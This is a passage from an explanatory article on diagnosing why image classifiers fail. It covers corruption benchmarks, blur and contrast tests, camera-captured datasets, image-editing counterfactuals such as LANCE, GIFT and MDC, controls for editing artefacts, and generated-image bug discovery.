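The average over the 15 types is the mean corruption error, or mCE. A second version, the relative corruption error, first subtracts each network's error rate on clean images. This version is closer to a causal effect because it counts only the errors that the degradation adds.

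A network can do better than AlexNet on corruption error but worse on relative corruption error. Suppose blur raises AlexNet's error rate from 44% to 84% and a newer network's from 24% to 66%. The newer network's corruption error is 66/84, or 79%. Its relative corruption error is 42/40, or 105%, because blur adds 42 percentage points to its error rate and 40 to AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich found this pattern in ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, which had an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%. Its corruption error was 71% for contrast and between 75% and 89% for the four blurs.

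The degraded images are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with added noise also has slight compression damage. In a test of blur alone, the sharp copies should go through the same compression.

Newer networks do better on degraded images. *DINOv3* (2025) presents an image network, trained without human labels, that had the best ImageNet-C result of the models compared. That result covers every type of degradation in ImageNet-C, so it doesn't show how many errors blur still causes. *Align & Invert* (2025) compared the internal features that DINOv3's predecessor, DINOv2, produced for 100 ImageNet images before and after blurring. The features changed little even when the images looked badly degraded. This suggests that DINOv2 tolerates blur well, but the comparison didn't measure classification errors.

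*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies the same scoring to current vision-language models, which answer questions about degraded images. It divides each model's errors by those of the weakest model in the comparison instead of AlexNet's, so its scores aren't comparable with those from 2019. On MMBench, a general test, Qwen3-VL-30B scored 56% to 71%, depending on the category of degradation. On the harder MMMU-Pro, overall scores clustered near 100%, and Gemma-3-12B had its worst result, 102.3%, on blur. These scores use total error rates, so a model that answers more questions correctly on clean images can get a lower score even if blur adds just as many errors.

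Sensitivity to blur also varies between models. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 84 CLIP models in which the design of the image network strongly affected how sensitive a model was to blur. A developer therefore has to test blur on their own classifier instead of relying on a published benchmark.

### How much of the gap does blur explain?

Suppose that in collected photos, the classifier from the worked example gets 35% of the blurry images wrong and 15% of the sharp ones. In the test, blur accounted for 12 points, so it would explain about 60% of this 20-point gap. The other 8 points would come from other differences, such as darkness or smaller objects. The confidence interval for blur's effect is 8 to 16 points, so its share could be between 40% and 80%, and uncertainty in the gap itself would widen that range.

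This calculation assumes that blur does as much harm to the test images as to the images in the slice. Suppose the classifier's error rates are as follows:

| | Sharp | Blurred | Effect of blur |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Day | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| Night | 20% | 45% | 25 points |

If most of the slice was photographed at night, blurring daytime photos would show an effect of 5 points and greatly understate the harm. Blurring sharp night photos would show an effect of 25 points. But part of that effect occurs only when a photo is both dark and blurred, so better lighting would prevent some of the same errors as a steadier camera. The shares of the gap that darkness and blur explain therefore needn't add up to 100%.

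Breaking the results down by type of image helps to find such differences. *VisMoDAI*, a tool by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), does this for a model that writes captions. It degrades images in 16 ways at five severities and shows which skills get worse, such as counting objects or naming colours, and which groups of images are affected most.

Even a large effect shows only that blur of this strength *can* cause errors in this classifier, not that it caused the errors in the slice. In the worked example, the classifier got 48 images wrong whether or not they were blurred, and the same may be true of some photos in the slice. To find out whether blur caused the errors there, the developer has to remove it from those photos.

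### Undoing the damage

For contrast, this reverse test is fairly easy. The formula for lowering contrast can be solved for the original image:

$$I=m+\frac{I_{\text{low}}-m}{c}.$$

Restoring the contrast doesn't fully recover the original image. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels of brightness, and with $c=0.2$ the original range shrinks to about 51 of them. Stretching that range again leaves steps of five levels between neighbouring shades and amplifies any noise, but most edges and shapes return. If this corrects many more of the classifier's answers than it spoils, low contrast probably contributed to the errors.

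Hendrycks and Dietterich tried a related repair that evens out contrast within small regions of an image. They trained ResNet-50 for five more passes through training images processed this way, and its mCE fell from 76.7% to 74.5%. This improvement is only weak evidence that low contrast had caused errors, because they also retrained the network and mCE averages all 15 types of degradation. They also tried removing noise from images, but this was unsuccessful.

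Blur is much harder to undo because it destroys fine detail. Consider a pattern of stripes that repeats every six pixels, with 100 levels of brightness between the light and dark stripes. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels multiplies the contrast of a pattern that repeats every $p$ pixels by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/p^2}.$$

With $\sigma=3$ and $p=6$, the factor is about 0.007, so the difference shrinks from 100 levels to 0.7. The file stores only whole levels, so the stripes almost disappear. A plain grey surface would have produced nearly the same file, and no calculation can determine which of the two was photographed.

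A deblurring model fills in missing detail with detail that was common in its training pictures. If a smudge on the water could be a boat or a rock, the model may draw a boat. The classifier then labels the image "boat", but the developer can't tell whether that label comes from recovered or invented detail.

A failed repair isn't evidence that blur was harmless either, because the lost detail may still be missing or the repair may have done its own damage. *Blur Interpolation Transformer for Real-World Motion from Blur* (2022) reports that a model trained on artificial blur to turn blurred pictures into sharp video frames produced visible artifacts on real photos. *Beyond Feature Fidelity* tried to repair a model's internal representation of the image instead of the pixels. Accuracy barely changed at the three levels of blur, going from 59.3% to 60.2%, staying at 59.8%, and going from 55.3%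 to 54.6%.

A second photo of the same scene avoids the problem. *Blur Interpolation Transformer* describes a double camera, built to collect training data, that recorded 55 pairs of videos by filming each scene with two exposure times at once. The 18-millisecond exposure records motion blur, while the exposure of about 2 milliseconds stays sharp. A developer could run a classifier on pairs like these and count how many errors on the blurred frames disappear on the sharp ones. The short exposure collects less light, so the developer would also need to check that differences in brightness and noise don't explain the result.

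### Is artificial blur like camera blur?

An obvious objection to the test is that a formula applied to a finished photo doesn't reproduce what happens inside a camera. *Realistic Blur Synthesis for Learning Image Deblurring* (2022) compares real motion blur with the usual imitation, which averages a series of sharp video frames, and finds four main differences:

- Averaging a few separate frames can leave gaps in the path of a moving object, while a real exposure is continuous.
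- Very bright areas exceed the sensor's maximum in a real photo.
- Real sensors add noise.
- The camera's own processing then changes both the blur and the noise.

The second difference matters most for pictures with lamps or headlights. Suppose a street lamp is ten times brighter than the sensor's maximum, and the camera's movement spreads its light evenly over ten pixels. Each pixel reaches the maximum, so the photo shows a bright streak. A sharp photo records the lamp at only the maximum, so blurring that photo spreads this value over ten pixels and leaves a streak a tenth as bright. A classifier might react quite differently to the two streaks.

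Blurring a finished photo also affects noise differently from real motion blur. In a camera, motion blurs the light before the sensor adds noise, so the noise stays sharp. Blurring the finished photo smooths the noise along with the object. A developer can reduce this difference by adding noise after the blur.

The test should also use the same kind of blur as the images in the slice have. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training a network on one type of blur wasn't enough to protect it from other types.

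### Photographing the same picture again

Researchers have also changed images with a real camera. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) showed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen and photographed them with the room lights on and off. They varied the shutter speed, the aperture (the width of the lens opening) and the ISO (the sensor's sensitivity to light). The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photos.

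They then trained versions of ResNet-50 in different ways and measured their accuracy on artificial and camera-made degradation:

| Training images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---:|---:|
| With simple digital colour changes | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| With stronger digital changes as well | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| With re-photographed pictures instead | 51.8% | 55.8% |

The stronger digital changes helped on artificially degraded images but slightly hurt on images degraded by the camera. A classifier's sensitivity to artificial degradation therefore doesn't reliably predict its sensitivity to camera degradation.

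However, these photos are better evidence about exposure than about blur. A slow shutter blurs moving objects, but the screen was still, so the slow shutter should mostly have made the photo brighter. The team also notes that a glowing screen doesn't behave like a real object under a lamp.

A follow-up dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, deals with the second problem. To build it, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025, *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*) took 192,000 photos of subjects that don't give off light, under six lighting conditions. According to Wei and colleagues, the subjects were printed pictures. The largest version of DINOv2 was 94.7% accurate on the original pictures. On the new photos, its accuracy was 62.8% with the camera's automatic exposure and averaged 35.3% over 27 manual settings.

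For each scene, Baek and colleagues also selected the one photo of the 27 on which the classifier was most confident, and accuracy rose to 82.9%. The picture and the lighting were the same in all 27 photos, so this is good evidence that camera settings caused many of the errors. The settings that worked best sometimes produced photos so dark or bright that people struggled to make out the details. A developer who judges by eye how badly a photo is degraded, as when matching the strength of blur, can therefore misjudge how hard the photo is to classify.

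The camera experiments also show that the reverse test for contrast has limits. Stretching the brightness levels works when a formula has squeezed them together, but it can't recover detail lost in an overexposed sky. In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested seven methods that adapt CLIP to each new image. All seven became less accurate on the screen photos when they could also try digital changes of hue, saturation and brightness. Combining several real photos taken at different settings raised accuracy to 87.9%, compared with 58.2% for the best of the seven methods using automatic exposure. Low contrast caused by poor exposure may therefore be as hard to undo as blur.

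Artificial degradation can still help to predict which images a classifier will get wrong when they are photographed with a real camera. Wei and colleagues tested 44 classifiers, including DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, on 1,000 pictures that appear in both camera datasets. They degraded each picture using nine types of degradation at two severities each. For each classifier, they took the pictures it recognised when clean and ranked them by the probability it gave the correct class after degradation, treating those with the lowest probability as most at risk.

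When the camera's effects were mild, the riskiest 20% of pictures included 67% of the failures on the screen photos and 45% of those on the printed ones. When pictures were ranked by the classifier's confidence on the clean picture instead, the shares were 58% and 36%. Each picture's own response helped predict failures, since the AUC fell from about 0.85 to 0.55 on the screen photos and from 0.80 to 0.58 on the prints when the researchers swapped scores between pictures of the same class.

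For the most extreme settings on the printed pictures, the AUC was 0.51, no better than guessing. Artificial degradation also helped predict each classifier's overall accuracy under mild camera effects. The average prediction error fell from 4.9 to 2.7 percentage points for the screen photos and from 6.6 to 3.0 for the prints.

These results support using artificial degradation as a first test when the damage in the slice is mild. But they combine nine types of degradation, and the camera mostly varied exposure, so they don't show how closely artificial blur matches the motion blur of a moving camera. If a decision depends on how closely they match, such as whether to buy a faster camera, photographing a few hundred scenes both ways would be worthwhile.

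## What does editing one attribute of an image show?

Researchers can blur a photo with a formula, but they use image-editing models to test conditions that no simple formula can change, such as the snow around a dog or the stage behind a guitarist. Given a photo and an instruction such as "remove the snow", the model returns an *edited counterpart*, a copy with one attribute changed. If the classifier misses the dog in the original but recognises it in the copy, the snow probably contributed to the error. This conclusion depends on the editing model having changed nothing else that affects the classifier's output.

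### Editing a picture through its caption

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) is an early automatic version of this test. A captioning model describes a picture, for example as "huskies pulling a dog sled". A language model then changes one thing in the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the type of picture (for example, from a photo to a painting). The program drops any change too close to the class name, so that the correct label stays the same. The image generator Stable Diffusion then redraws the picture to match the new caption. It starts from noise that would reproduce the original picture and reuses parts of that process, so the layout stays similar.

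The team used 15 ImageNet classes that networks often recognise by their surroundings, with 50 pictures of each. The table shows the accuracy of four networks:

| Pictures | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.4% | 56.3% |
| Redrawn with the same caption | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Redrawn with a random word replaced | 78.8% | 81.9% | 85.8% | 50.1% |
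| Redrawn with LANCE's targeted change | 74.0% | 79.0% | 81.2% | 48.3% |

The second row is a control in which the generator redrew the pictures with the same caption. Accuracy barely changed, so redrawing alone doesn't explain the errors. But editing disturbs the pictures more than redrawing does. The FID, which measures how much two sets of images differ statistically, was 13.6 for the redrawn pictures, 51.6 for the random changes and 55.4 for the targeted ones. The random changes are therefore a better control for damage done by editing. Compared with them, the targeted changes lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 4.8 points.

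Some of the edited pictures may no longer have shown the labelled object. Fifteen people rated a sample of 50 edits and found the original label still plausible in 95% of cases. If the other 5% had lost the object, a network that classified 80% of those pictures correctly before the edit would lose up to four points of accuracy for that reason alone.

To test a single reported condition, the developer needs to know the effect of one change. When the edit turned a car into a bus, ResNet-50's probability for "seat belt" changed by 31 percentage points on average. This average ignores the direction of each change, so random disturbance would also make it larger than zero. The developer should compare it with the same average for images redrawn without the edit.

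Another edit replaced the huskies with schnauzers, and ResNet-50's top answer changed from "dog sled" to "standard schnauzer". The new answer is arguably correct, since the edited picture shows schnauzers and ImageNet has a class for them. Prabhu and colleagues suggest that the answer changed because few schnauzers pulled sleds in the training pictures, which may also be true.

### How GIFT finds and tests an explanation

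LANCE tests changes without first identifying which ones are likely to affect the classifier's answer. GIFT, a four-stage method by Zablocki and colleagues, begins with changes known to alter that answer. It explains correct answers as well as mistakes, so it doesn't need the true labels.

In the first stage, an algorithm alters each picture as little as possible until the classifier's output changes. It makes the edits with a generative model, so they affect visible things such as objects and faces. For a classifier that detects red metal objects, it might turn a red metal ball brown.

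In the second stage, a vision-language model compares each picture with its altered version and lists the differences. For a street scene, it might list a taxi in the leftmost lane, which was clear in the original.

In the third stage, a language model reads all these lists to find recurring changes. Its input shows which way each answer flipped but labels the two classes only as 0 and 1. Reading many lists together helps because one change can have several explanations. If turning a red ball brown flips the answer, the classifier could be responding to red objects, red metal objects or the absence of brown ones.

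The fourth stage tests the candidate explanations. A vision-language model first marks which pictures contain the concept $c$, and GIFT measures how closely its presence goes with the classifier's answer $y$:

$$DI(c,y)=\frac{I(c;y)}{H(c)}.$$

Here $H(c)$ is the uncertainty about whether a picture contains the concept, and $I(c;y)$ is how much knowing the classifier's answer reduces that uncertainty. The score is 0% if the concept and the answer are unrelated, and 100% if the answer determines whether a picture contains the concept. For faces and driving scenes, GIFT kept only concepts that scored at least 15%.

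An editing model then adds each remaining concept to pictures that lack it and removes it from pictures that have it. GIFT counts how often the answer changes, using 200 pictures for the artificial scenes and for the faces. Half of these come from each predicted class. The causal concept effect, defined earlier, is then

$$\text{CaCE}_c=\text{PNS}_{c,1}-\text{PNS}_{c,0},$$

where $\text{PNS}_{c,1}$ is the share of pictures in which the concept makes the answer 1 and its absence makes it 0, and $\text{PNS}_{c,0}$ is the share in which the reverse happens.

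The edits in the fourth stage follow a fixed instruction, whatever the classifier answers, so they can show how often a given change alters the answer. The pictures from the first stage couldn't replace this test because the algorithm kept changing them until the answer flipped.

### Artificial scenes with a known rule

Zablocki and colleagues first tried GIFT on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-drawn scenes with simple coloured objects. They trained 12 networks to detect targets such as "cyan object" or "yellow rubber object", and GIFT ranked the true rule first for 11 of them. For the twelfth, the language model had proposed "red object" and "metal object" separately, with effects of 42.9% and 11.6%. The researchers combined these by hand into "red metal object", which was the true rule, and the effect rose to 61.6%.

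This is a good result for the search, but it gives little evidence about the value of editing, because the correlation score had already ranked the true rule first in all 11 cases. The scenes probably contained few misleading correlations, so there was little for the edits to correct.

A small measured effect can come from poor editing, even when the concept fully determines the answer. The networks followed their rules on 96% to 99% of validation images, so perfect edits would have changed nearly every answer. But the measured effects of the true rules ranged from 24% to 72%, with the lowest for "metal object". To remove that concept, the editing model had to erase every metal object in a scene of up to ten objects, so it may often have missed some.

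The opposite problem also appeared in one of the networks that detected red metal objects, where "cube" had almost no correlation with the answer but an effect of 11.1%. Any added cube must have a colour and a material, so it may be red metal, and erasing the cubes also erases any red metal ones. A property that isn't in the rule could therefore have an effect of around ten points here.

### Signs of age with little effect

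The results on faces show why correlation isn't enough. The classifier judged whether celebrities looked old or young, and GIFT proposed 27 concepts that might make it answer "old". Six passed the correlation filter. The last two columns of the table convert the published percentages into numbers of pictures out of 200:

| Concept | Correlation score (DI) | Causal effect (CaCE) | Concept made the answer "old" | Concept made the answer "young" |
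|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Receding hairline | 29.9% | 2.0% | 10 | 6 |
| Neck wrinkles | 28.1% | 3.0% | 7 | 1 |
| Forehead wrinkles | 26.4% | 6.5% | 14 | 1 |
| Wrinkles around the eyes | 20.7% | 6.5% | 14 | 1 |
| Glasses | 16.5% | 11.5% | 32 | 9 |
| Drooping eyelids | 15.4% | 2.5% | 8 | 3 |

A receding hairline had the strongest correlation but the smallest effect. McNemar's test, used earlier for blur, gives $(10-6)^2/16=1$, below the usual threshold of 3.84, so these edits don't show that the hairline had any effect. Glasses had the largest effect, with a test value of 12.9, despite having nearly the weakest correlation. Zablocki and colleagues think the classifier learned to associate glasses with age because the two go together in the training data.

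Changing the hairline and the glasses together had an effect of 24.6%, compared with 13.5% for the sum of their separate effects, so the classifier does not ignore hairlines. It seems to respond when several signs of age occur at once. A test that changes one attribute at a time can miss this kind of cause.

The correlation filter may also have removed some real causes. Grey hair scored 12.3%, below the 15% cut-off, so GIFT never tested it by editing. The cut-off looks risky, since glasses only just passed it and turned out to matter most. The filter is there because editing takes more computation than tagging, but a developer with a short list could skip the filter.

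### A planted fault in a driving classifier

The third test used a classifier that decided from a dashboard photo whether a car could turn right. For an earlier study, a team including two of the GIFT researchers had deliberately trained it to answer "no" whenever there were vehicles in the left lane. Such a fault is hard to guess. When Zablocki and colleagues asked a language model what biases such a classifier might have, it listed 15, including the weather, the time of day and cycle lanes, but not vehicles in the left lane.

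GIFT found the fault. Its three strongest explanations for "cannot turn right" were dense traffic (an effect of 51%), dense traffic in the left lane (45%) and dense traffic close to the car (27%). GIFT missed the fault when the team replaced the descriptions of differences with a separate caption for each picture. With the same replacement on CLEVR, the language model could propose the true rule for only 4 of the 12 networks. In the earlier study, 65% of people who looked through altered pictures noticed the fault.

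The three effects can't be read as three separate causes. Adding dense traffic to a street usually puts some cars in the left lane, so the planted fault may account for most of the 51%. Separating the two would require adding cars everywhere except the left lane and measuring again. The editing models that GIFT used may not be able to do this, because Zablocki and colleagues report that such models struggle with instructions about the positions of several objects.

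### Turning the edit up gradually

The methods so far compare a picture with the attribute and a picture without it. Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, produce a series of pictures in which the attribute gradually becomes stronger. They do this with a setting that many editing models already have. Such a model starts from noise and removes a little of it at each step. If $e(z,c)$ is its estimate of the noise in the picture $z$ when it follows the instruction $c$, and $e(z,\varnothing)$ is its estimate without an instruction, it uses

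$$\bar e=e(z,\varnothing)+s\,\bigl[e(z,c)-e(z,\varnothing)\bigr].$$

A larger $s$ makes the model follow the instruction more strongly. If the instruction is to darken a dog's fur, raising $s$ in small steps gives a series of images in which the fur goes from light to dark.

A series can reveal an effect that a single comparison hides. Suppose an editing model turns a young person's brown hair grey and then white. An age classifier might take the person for older when the hair is grey, but for younger again when it is white, since some young people bleach their hair. If its probability for "old" runs 10%, 30%, 50%, 30%, 10%, the first and last pictures show no difference, although the probability changed by 20 points at every step. Penzel and Denzler therefore use the average size of the change along the series,

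$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\left|\nabla_x F(I_x)\right|,$$

where $I_x$ is the picture at strength $x$, $F$ is the classifier's output and $n$ is the number of pictures. Random fluctuation also raises this score. To check for it, they shuffle the outputs among the strengths 10,000 times and see whether the score for the real order is unusual.

They tested the method on three networks that classified photos as cats or dogs. One had trained on ordinary photos, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. As the fur of a light dog was darkened, each biased network switched its answer to the animal that had been dark in its training photos, while the ordinary network kept answering "dog". The scores alone would not have shown this because they were similar, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the ordinary one. Averaged over all the test photos of dark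 cats, the scores were further apart, at 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased networks and 0.0015 for the ordinary one.

Darkening the background of the dog photo gave scores between 0.00006 and 0.0006 and changed no answers, but all of these effects were significant in the shuffle test. A significant result means that the output changes systematically with the edit, but the change may be too small to cause errors.

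The researchers also trained eight types of network to classify people as young or old, and after each round of training they tested the effect of turning one young person's hair grey in a photo. Hair colour influenced the networks and changed some of their answers. For DenseNet121, the design that GIFT's age classifier also used, the influence rose and fell sharply even late in training, so a developer who retrains a classifier needs to repeat the test. The experiment used a single photo and different networks from GIFT's, but the result makes it more likely that GIFT's filter dropped a real cause when it dropped grey hair.

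Some attributes can be edited without a generative model. Coloured patches in skin photos can lead a classifier to answer "harmless mole", because they often occur in photos of harmless moles. Penzel and Denzler cut such patches out of real photos and blended them into ten photos of melanoma, a skin cancer, at increasing opacity. They therefore knew exactly which pixels they had changed. A ResNet-18 trained on data with this correlation changed its answer from "melanoma" to "harmless" as the patches became more opaque. Its score was 0.0053, compared with 0.0006 for a ResNet-18 trained on photos without patches.

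In another test, they photographed three toy animals from every angle on a turntable. CLIP matched each toy to its name best in side views and worst in front or back views. These photos can't contain editing artefacts, but three toys are too few to say much about animals in general.

### What else the edit changes

Editing models often change more of an image than they were asked to. The best figures come from *Model Diagnosis and Correction via Linguistic and Implicit Attribute Editing* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025; a different team from HiBug's), which describes a system called MDC. The paper compares eight editing methods on photos of dogs, birds and faces. It used CLIP to classify each photo, before and after the edit, on a list of appearance attributes that the edit should have left alone. Depending on the method and the photos, between 73% and 90% of these classifications stayed the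 same. MDC's own editor was the best of the eight on dogs and faces, but 10% to 12% of the classifications still changed. Some of CLIP's classifications may have changed when the attribute hadn't, so the true rate of unwanted changes could be lower.

*Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion based Image Editing* (2025) traces some of these changes to a vector at the end of the encoded instruction, which mixes the attributes of everything mentioned in the instruction. An edit meant for one object can then also change another object or an unrelated part of the picture.

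Another source is what the models have learned about people. When LANCE turned a woman into a lifeguard, the generator also made her look male and muscular. When it turned "people" into "athletes", it also changed their apparent race. If a classifier then gave a different answer, the developer couldn't tell whether the occupation or the altered appearance was responsible.

Edits can also fail in different ways for different people. *Evaluating Demographic Misrepresentation in Image-to-Image Portrait Editing* (2026) applies the same instructions to portraits of different people and describes two such failures. In "soft erasure", the model silently makes the requested edit weakly or not at all. In "stereotype replacement", it adds stereotyped changes that the instruction didn't mention. These failures can distort a test of whether glasses confuse a face classifier more for one group than for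 another. If the editing model often fails to add glasses to faces from one group, the classifier will seem less sensitive to glasses in that group even if it isn't.

The developer should also decide what the flagged factor includes before looking at the results. Real snow, for example, reflects light onto an animal from below and hides its feet. An edit that only paints the ground white tests something narrower than snow, while one that also changes the light and hides the feet can't show which of these changes matters.

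### Controls for an editing test

The most useful control is a *neutral edit*, which puts the picture through the same process without changing the flagged factor. In a test of whether a stage makes guitars harder to recognise, for example, the developer could replace one stage with another. Any errors this adds come from the editing, and the developer can subtract them from the errors after the real edit. Redrawing the picture with an unchanged caption, as in LANCE, is a weaker control because it disturbs the picture less.

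Editing in both directions gives a second estimate of the damage. Suppose that adding a stage to photos taken at home raises the error rate by 14 points, and removing the stage from concert photos lowers it by 6. If the stage adds $b$ points and the editing itself adds $a$ points in both cases, then

$$b+a=14,\qquad -b+a=-6,$$

which gives $b=10$ and $a=4$. The developer who only added stages would have overstated the effect, and the one who only removed them would have understated it. The calculation assumes that the stage matters equally in both sets of photos. A neutral edit should raise the error rate by about four points if the assumptions are right.

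The developer also has to check that the edit changed the attribute. *SafeFix* (2025), which edits real training images to repair classifiers, uses a vision-language model to discard copies that don't show the intended attribute, because generators are unreliable with details such as skin tone and hair colour. Without this check, failed edits shrink the measured effect. If 40% of the edits do nothing, a true effect of ten points is measured as six. But discarding the failures changes the sample. If an editing model fails mostly on cluttered pictures, the result applies mainly to tidy ones, so it's worth reporting the figures both with and without the discarded pictures.

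Someone who doesn't know what the classifier answered should also look at a sample of the edited pictures and say whether the guitar is still there and recognisable. In one of LANCE's failures, a typewriter became a stapler in a picture labelled "space bar". The program allowed the change because the caption didn't name the space bar.

It also helps to make several versions of each edit. *RePair* (2026), which corrects search systems, takes a wrongly returned item and edits only what keeps it from matching the query. The editor produces several candidates from different random starting points, and the method picks one. A developer can do the same but has to choose the version before running the classifier. Otherwise the developer could easily keep the versions that change the answer, and the test would have the same flaw as GIFT's first stage.

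Finally, the developer should repeat the test with a second editing model. If the effect appears with only one model, an artefact is a likely explanation. Two models are a weaker check if they share a generator. LANCE used Stable Diffusion, and GIFT used versions of it for all three of its datasets, so agreement between them could come from an artefact that Stable Diffusion introduces in both.

### Does a successful repair prove the cause?

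If retraining on snowy pictures removes a classifier's errors, for instance, developers often conclude that snow caused them. MDC tests possible causes before retraining. It looks for patterns in a classifier's errors, proposes attributes that might cause them, and edits those attributes into pictures to see whether the classifier performs worse. It then retrains the classifier on pictures edited to show the confirmed attributes.

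One of its tests concerns face anti-spoofing, in which a classifier decides whether a camera sees a real face or a fake, such as a printed photo. One candidate cause of errors was an overall orange colour. When MDC gave real faces this colour, the classifier's score for "real" fell for most of them. An orange tint is one of the few attributes here that a simple formula could also produce, so a developer could easily confirm this result without a generative model.

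For the repair, Chen and colleagues replaced part of the training set with edited pictures, so the amount of data stayed the same. They compared MDC's edits with edits made by LANCE. In the table, both methods used their top two attributes. CUB and NABirds are collections of bird photos, and the figures are accuracies at naming the species:

| Classifier and test set | Original training | With LANCE's edits | With MDC's edits |
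|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ViT-L/14, CUB | 90.8% | 91.7% | 91.9% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, CUB | 76.8% | 78.5% | 81.6% |
| DINOv2, CUB | 82.2% | 84.0% | 86.0% |
| ViT-L/14, NABirds | 92.0% | 91.9% | 93.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, NABirds | 85.8% | 86.5% | 86.3% |
| DINOv2, NABirds | 84.4% | 84.7% | 85.6% |

MDC had diagnosed only the first classifier, ViT-L/14, which gained 1.1 points on CUB. The two classifiers it had not diagnosed gained 4.8 and 3.8. They had more room to improve, and different classifiers may share some weaknesses. But varied training pictures often help a classifier in general, which would produce the same pattern. The researchers also measured the repair on the same CUB test pictures that MDC had used to find the attributes. NABirds was not used in the diagnosis, so its smaller gains are better evidence than those on CUB.

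The results for faces are stronger. Chen and colleagues measured the average of two error rates, the share of fakes accepted and the share of real faces rejected. On a face dataset they hadn't used for the diagnosis, this average fell from 6.2% to 5.7% with LANCE's edits and to 2.5% with MDC's. More data can't explain MDC's gain, and the LANCE result suggests that edited pictures alone don't produce one that large.

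Even so, the two sets of pictures differ in more than the chosen attributes. MDC's own editor can copy the look of a group of misclassified pictures, including features that no phrase describes accurately. This probably makes the repair better, but it also makes it harder to attribute the improvement to a named attribute such as the orange colour, because the edited pictures may share other features with the misclassified ones.

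In another experiment, the team added an edited copy of the whole training set to the original. The average error on the same test faces fell from 6.2% to 2.4%. Adding the real validation pictures instead lowered it to 4.0%. The team concludes that the edited pictures are more useful than the real ones. But the edited copy doubled the training data, and the validation set may have been smaller, so this experiment can't separate the benefit of the edited attribute from the benefit of extra pictures.

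As with retraining on blurry images, a fair test needs a second retraining run with equally many images that lack the flagged factor. Here, the same editor should produce both sets. Suppose a classifier is 60% accurate on snowy photos, and retraining raises this to 75% with snowy edits but to 68% with neutral edits of the same photos. Snow then accounts for only 7 of the 15 points gained. The developer should also compare the gains on photos without snow. If snowy edits help those photos just as much, the extra snow probably didn't matter.

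Edited pictures can isolate one attribute better than newly collected ones. Real photos of animals in snow may also show smaller, more distant animals, so a classifier retrained on them could improve because it learned to handle distance. Similarly, HiBug2's repair with new pictures of white, sitting teddy bears couldn't show which of the two attributes had caused the errors.

If the retrained classifier passes this comparison, there is good evidence that its training set had too few examples of the flagged factor. This goes further than showing that snow changes the classifier's answers. But a repair can fail even when the flagged factor does cause errors, perhaps because the factor hides details that training can't restore. It can also fail because the editing left traces. If the developer edits only the pictures of dogs, the classifier may learn to recognise edited pictures and call them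 all dogs, which adds a new shortcut to the old one.

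## Can an automated agent find the cause, and how is it checked?

An editing test needs someone to choose an attribute, make the edits, run the classifier and decide what to try next. Since 2022, researchers have automated more and more of this work. Some systems leave all of it to an *agent*, here a language model that designs and runs its own experiments. To measure how often an agent reaches a wrong conclusion, researchers test it on classifiers in which they have planted a fault, so that they know the right answer in advance.

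### Generating the failures

Slice discovery methods find only the failures that a collection of photos contains. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) avoids this limit by generating the pictures. The image generator Imagen produces pictures from a plain prompt such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and the classifier labels them. The method groups misclassified pictures that look alike and received the same wrong label. A captioning model describes each group, and Imagen generates new pictures from the description. If the classifier fails more often on these than on pictures from the plain prompt, the description passes the test. The method then tries each sentence of the description separately to see which ones matter.

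The second round of pictures avoids the problem of the 40 missed boats, because the pictures come from the words alone and include those that the classifier gets right. The table shows how often a ResNet-50 gave one particular wrong label with and without the condition that the method found:

| Class | Wrong label | Condition | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Persian cat | Snow leopard | Green background | 0.00022% | 0.0032% |
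| Fly | Bee | On a flower | 0.0014% | 0.72% |
| Crayfish | Chain-link fence | In a net | 0.00047% | 1.73% |

The rates rose about 500-fold for flies and 3,700-fold for crayfish but stayed below 2%. When the team counted other wrong labels too, the failure rate for crayfish rose from 0.9% to 6.3%, an increase of 5.4 points, which is less than the ten that Domino requires. But the generated pictures were easier than ImageNet's own test pictures, where the network failed on 18% of the crayfish.

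The researchers control the caption, so photographers' habits can't explain a link between the flower and the error. But adding a sentence to a prompt generates a new picture instead of editing the original, so other details can change too. The fly may be smaller or the light brighter. The picture may even show a bee, since Imagen drew the wrong object 1.45% of the time with unambiguous prompts, twice the rate at which the network mistook flies on flowers for bees.

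Wiles and colleagues therefore repeated the test with other pictures. In images generated by DALL·E 2, the network mistook none of 30 plain flies for bees, but nine of 30 flies on flowers. In photos from Google's image search, the number of flies mistaken for bees rose from none to two in 30, and the number of crayfish mistaken for fences rose from none to four.

In a larger, less encouraging check, the team found conditions for 36 more pairs of labels and downloaded 100 photos for each prompt. The mistake appeared on real photos for only six pairs, such as robins taken for hummingbirds, where the rate rose from 1% to 10% when the robin was flying. Wiles and colleagues presume that 100 photos were too few to show the other mistakes. This is plausible for rare mistakes, but the network had labelled 75% of the generated white envelopes with a red dot as ping-pong balls, and even a 5% rate on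 real photos would almost certainly produce a mistake in 100 photos. Either the downloaded photos didn't match the prompt, or real photos rarely look like the generated envelopes.

### Searching combinations and planting errors

This method also depends on which conditions the generator happens to produce. Wiles and colleagues report that the search found that a green background led the network to misclassify Persian cats as snow leopards, but it missed snow, which caused this error five times as often.

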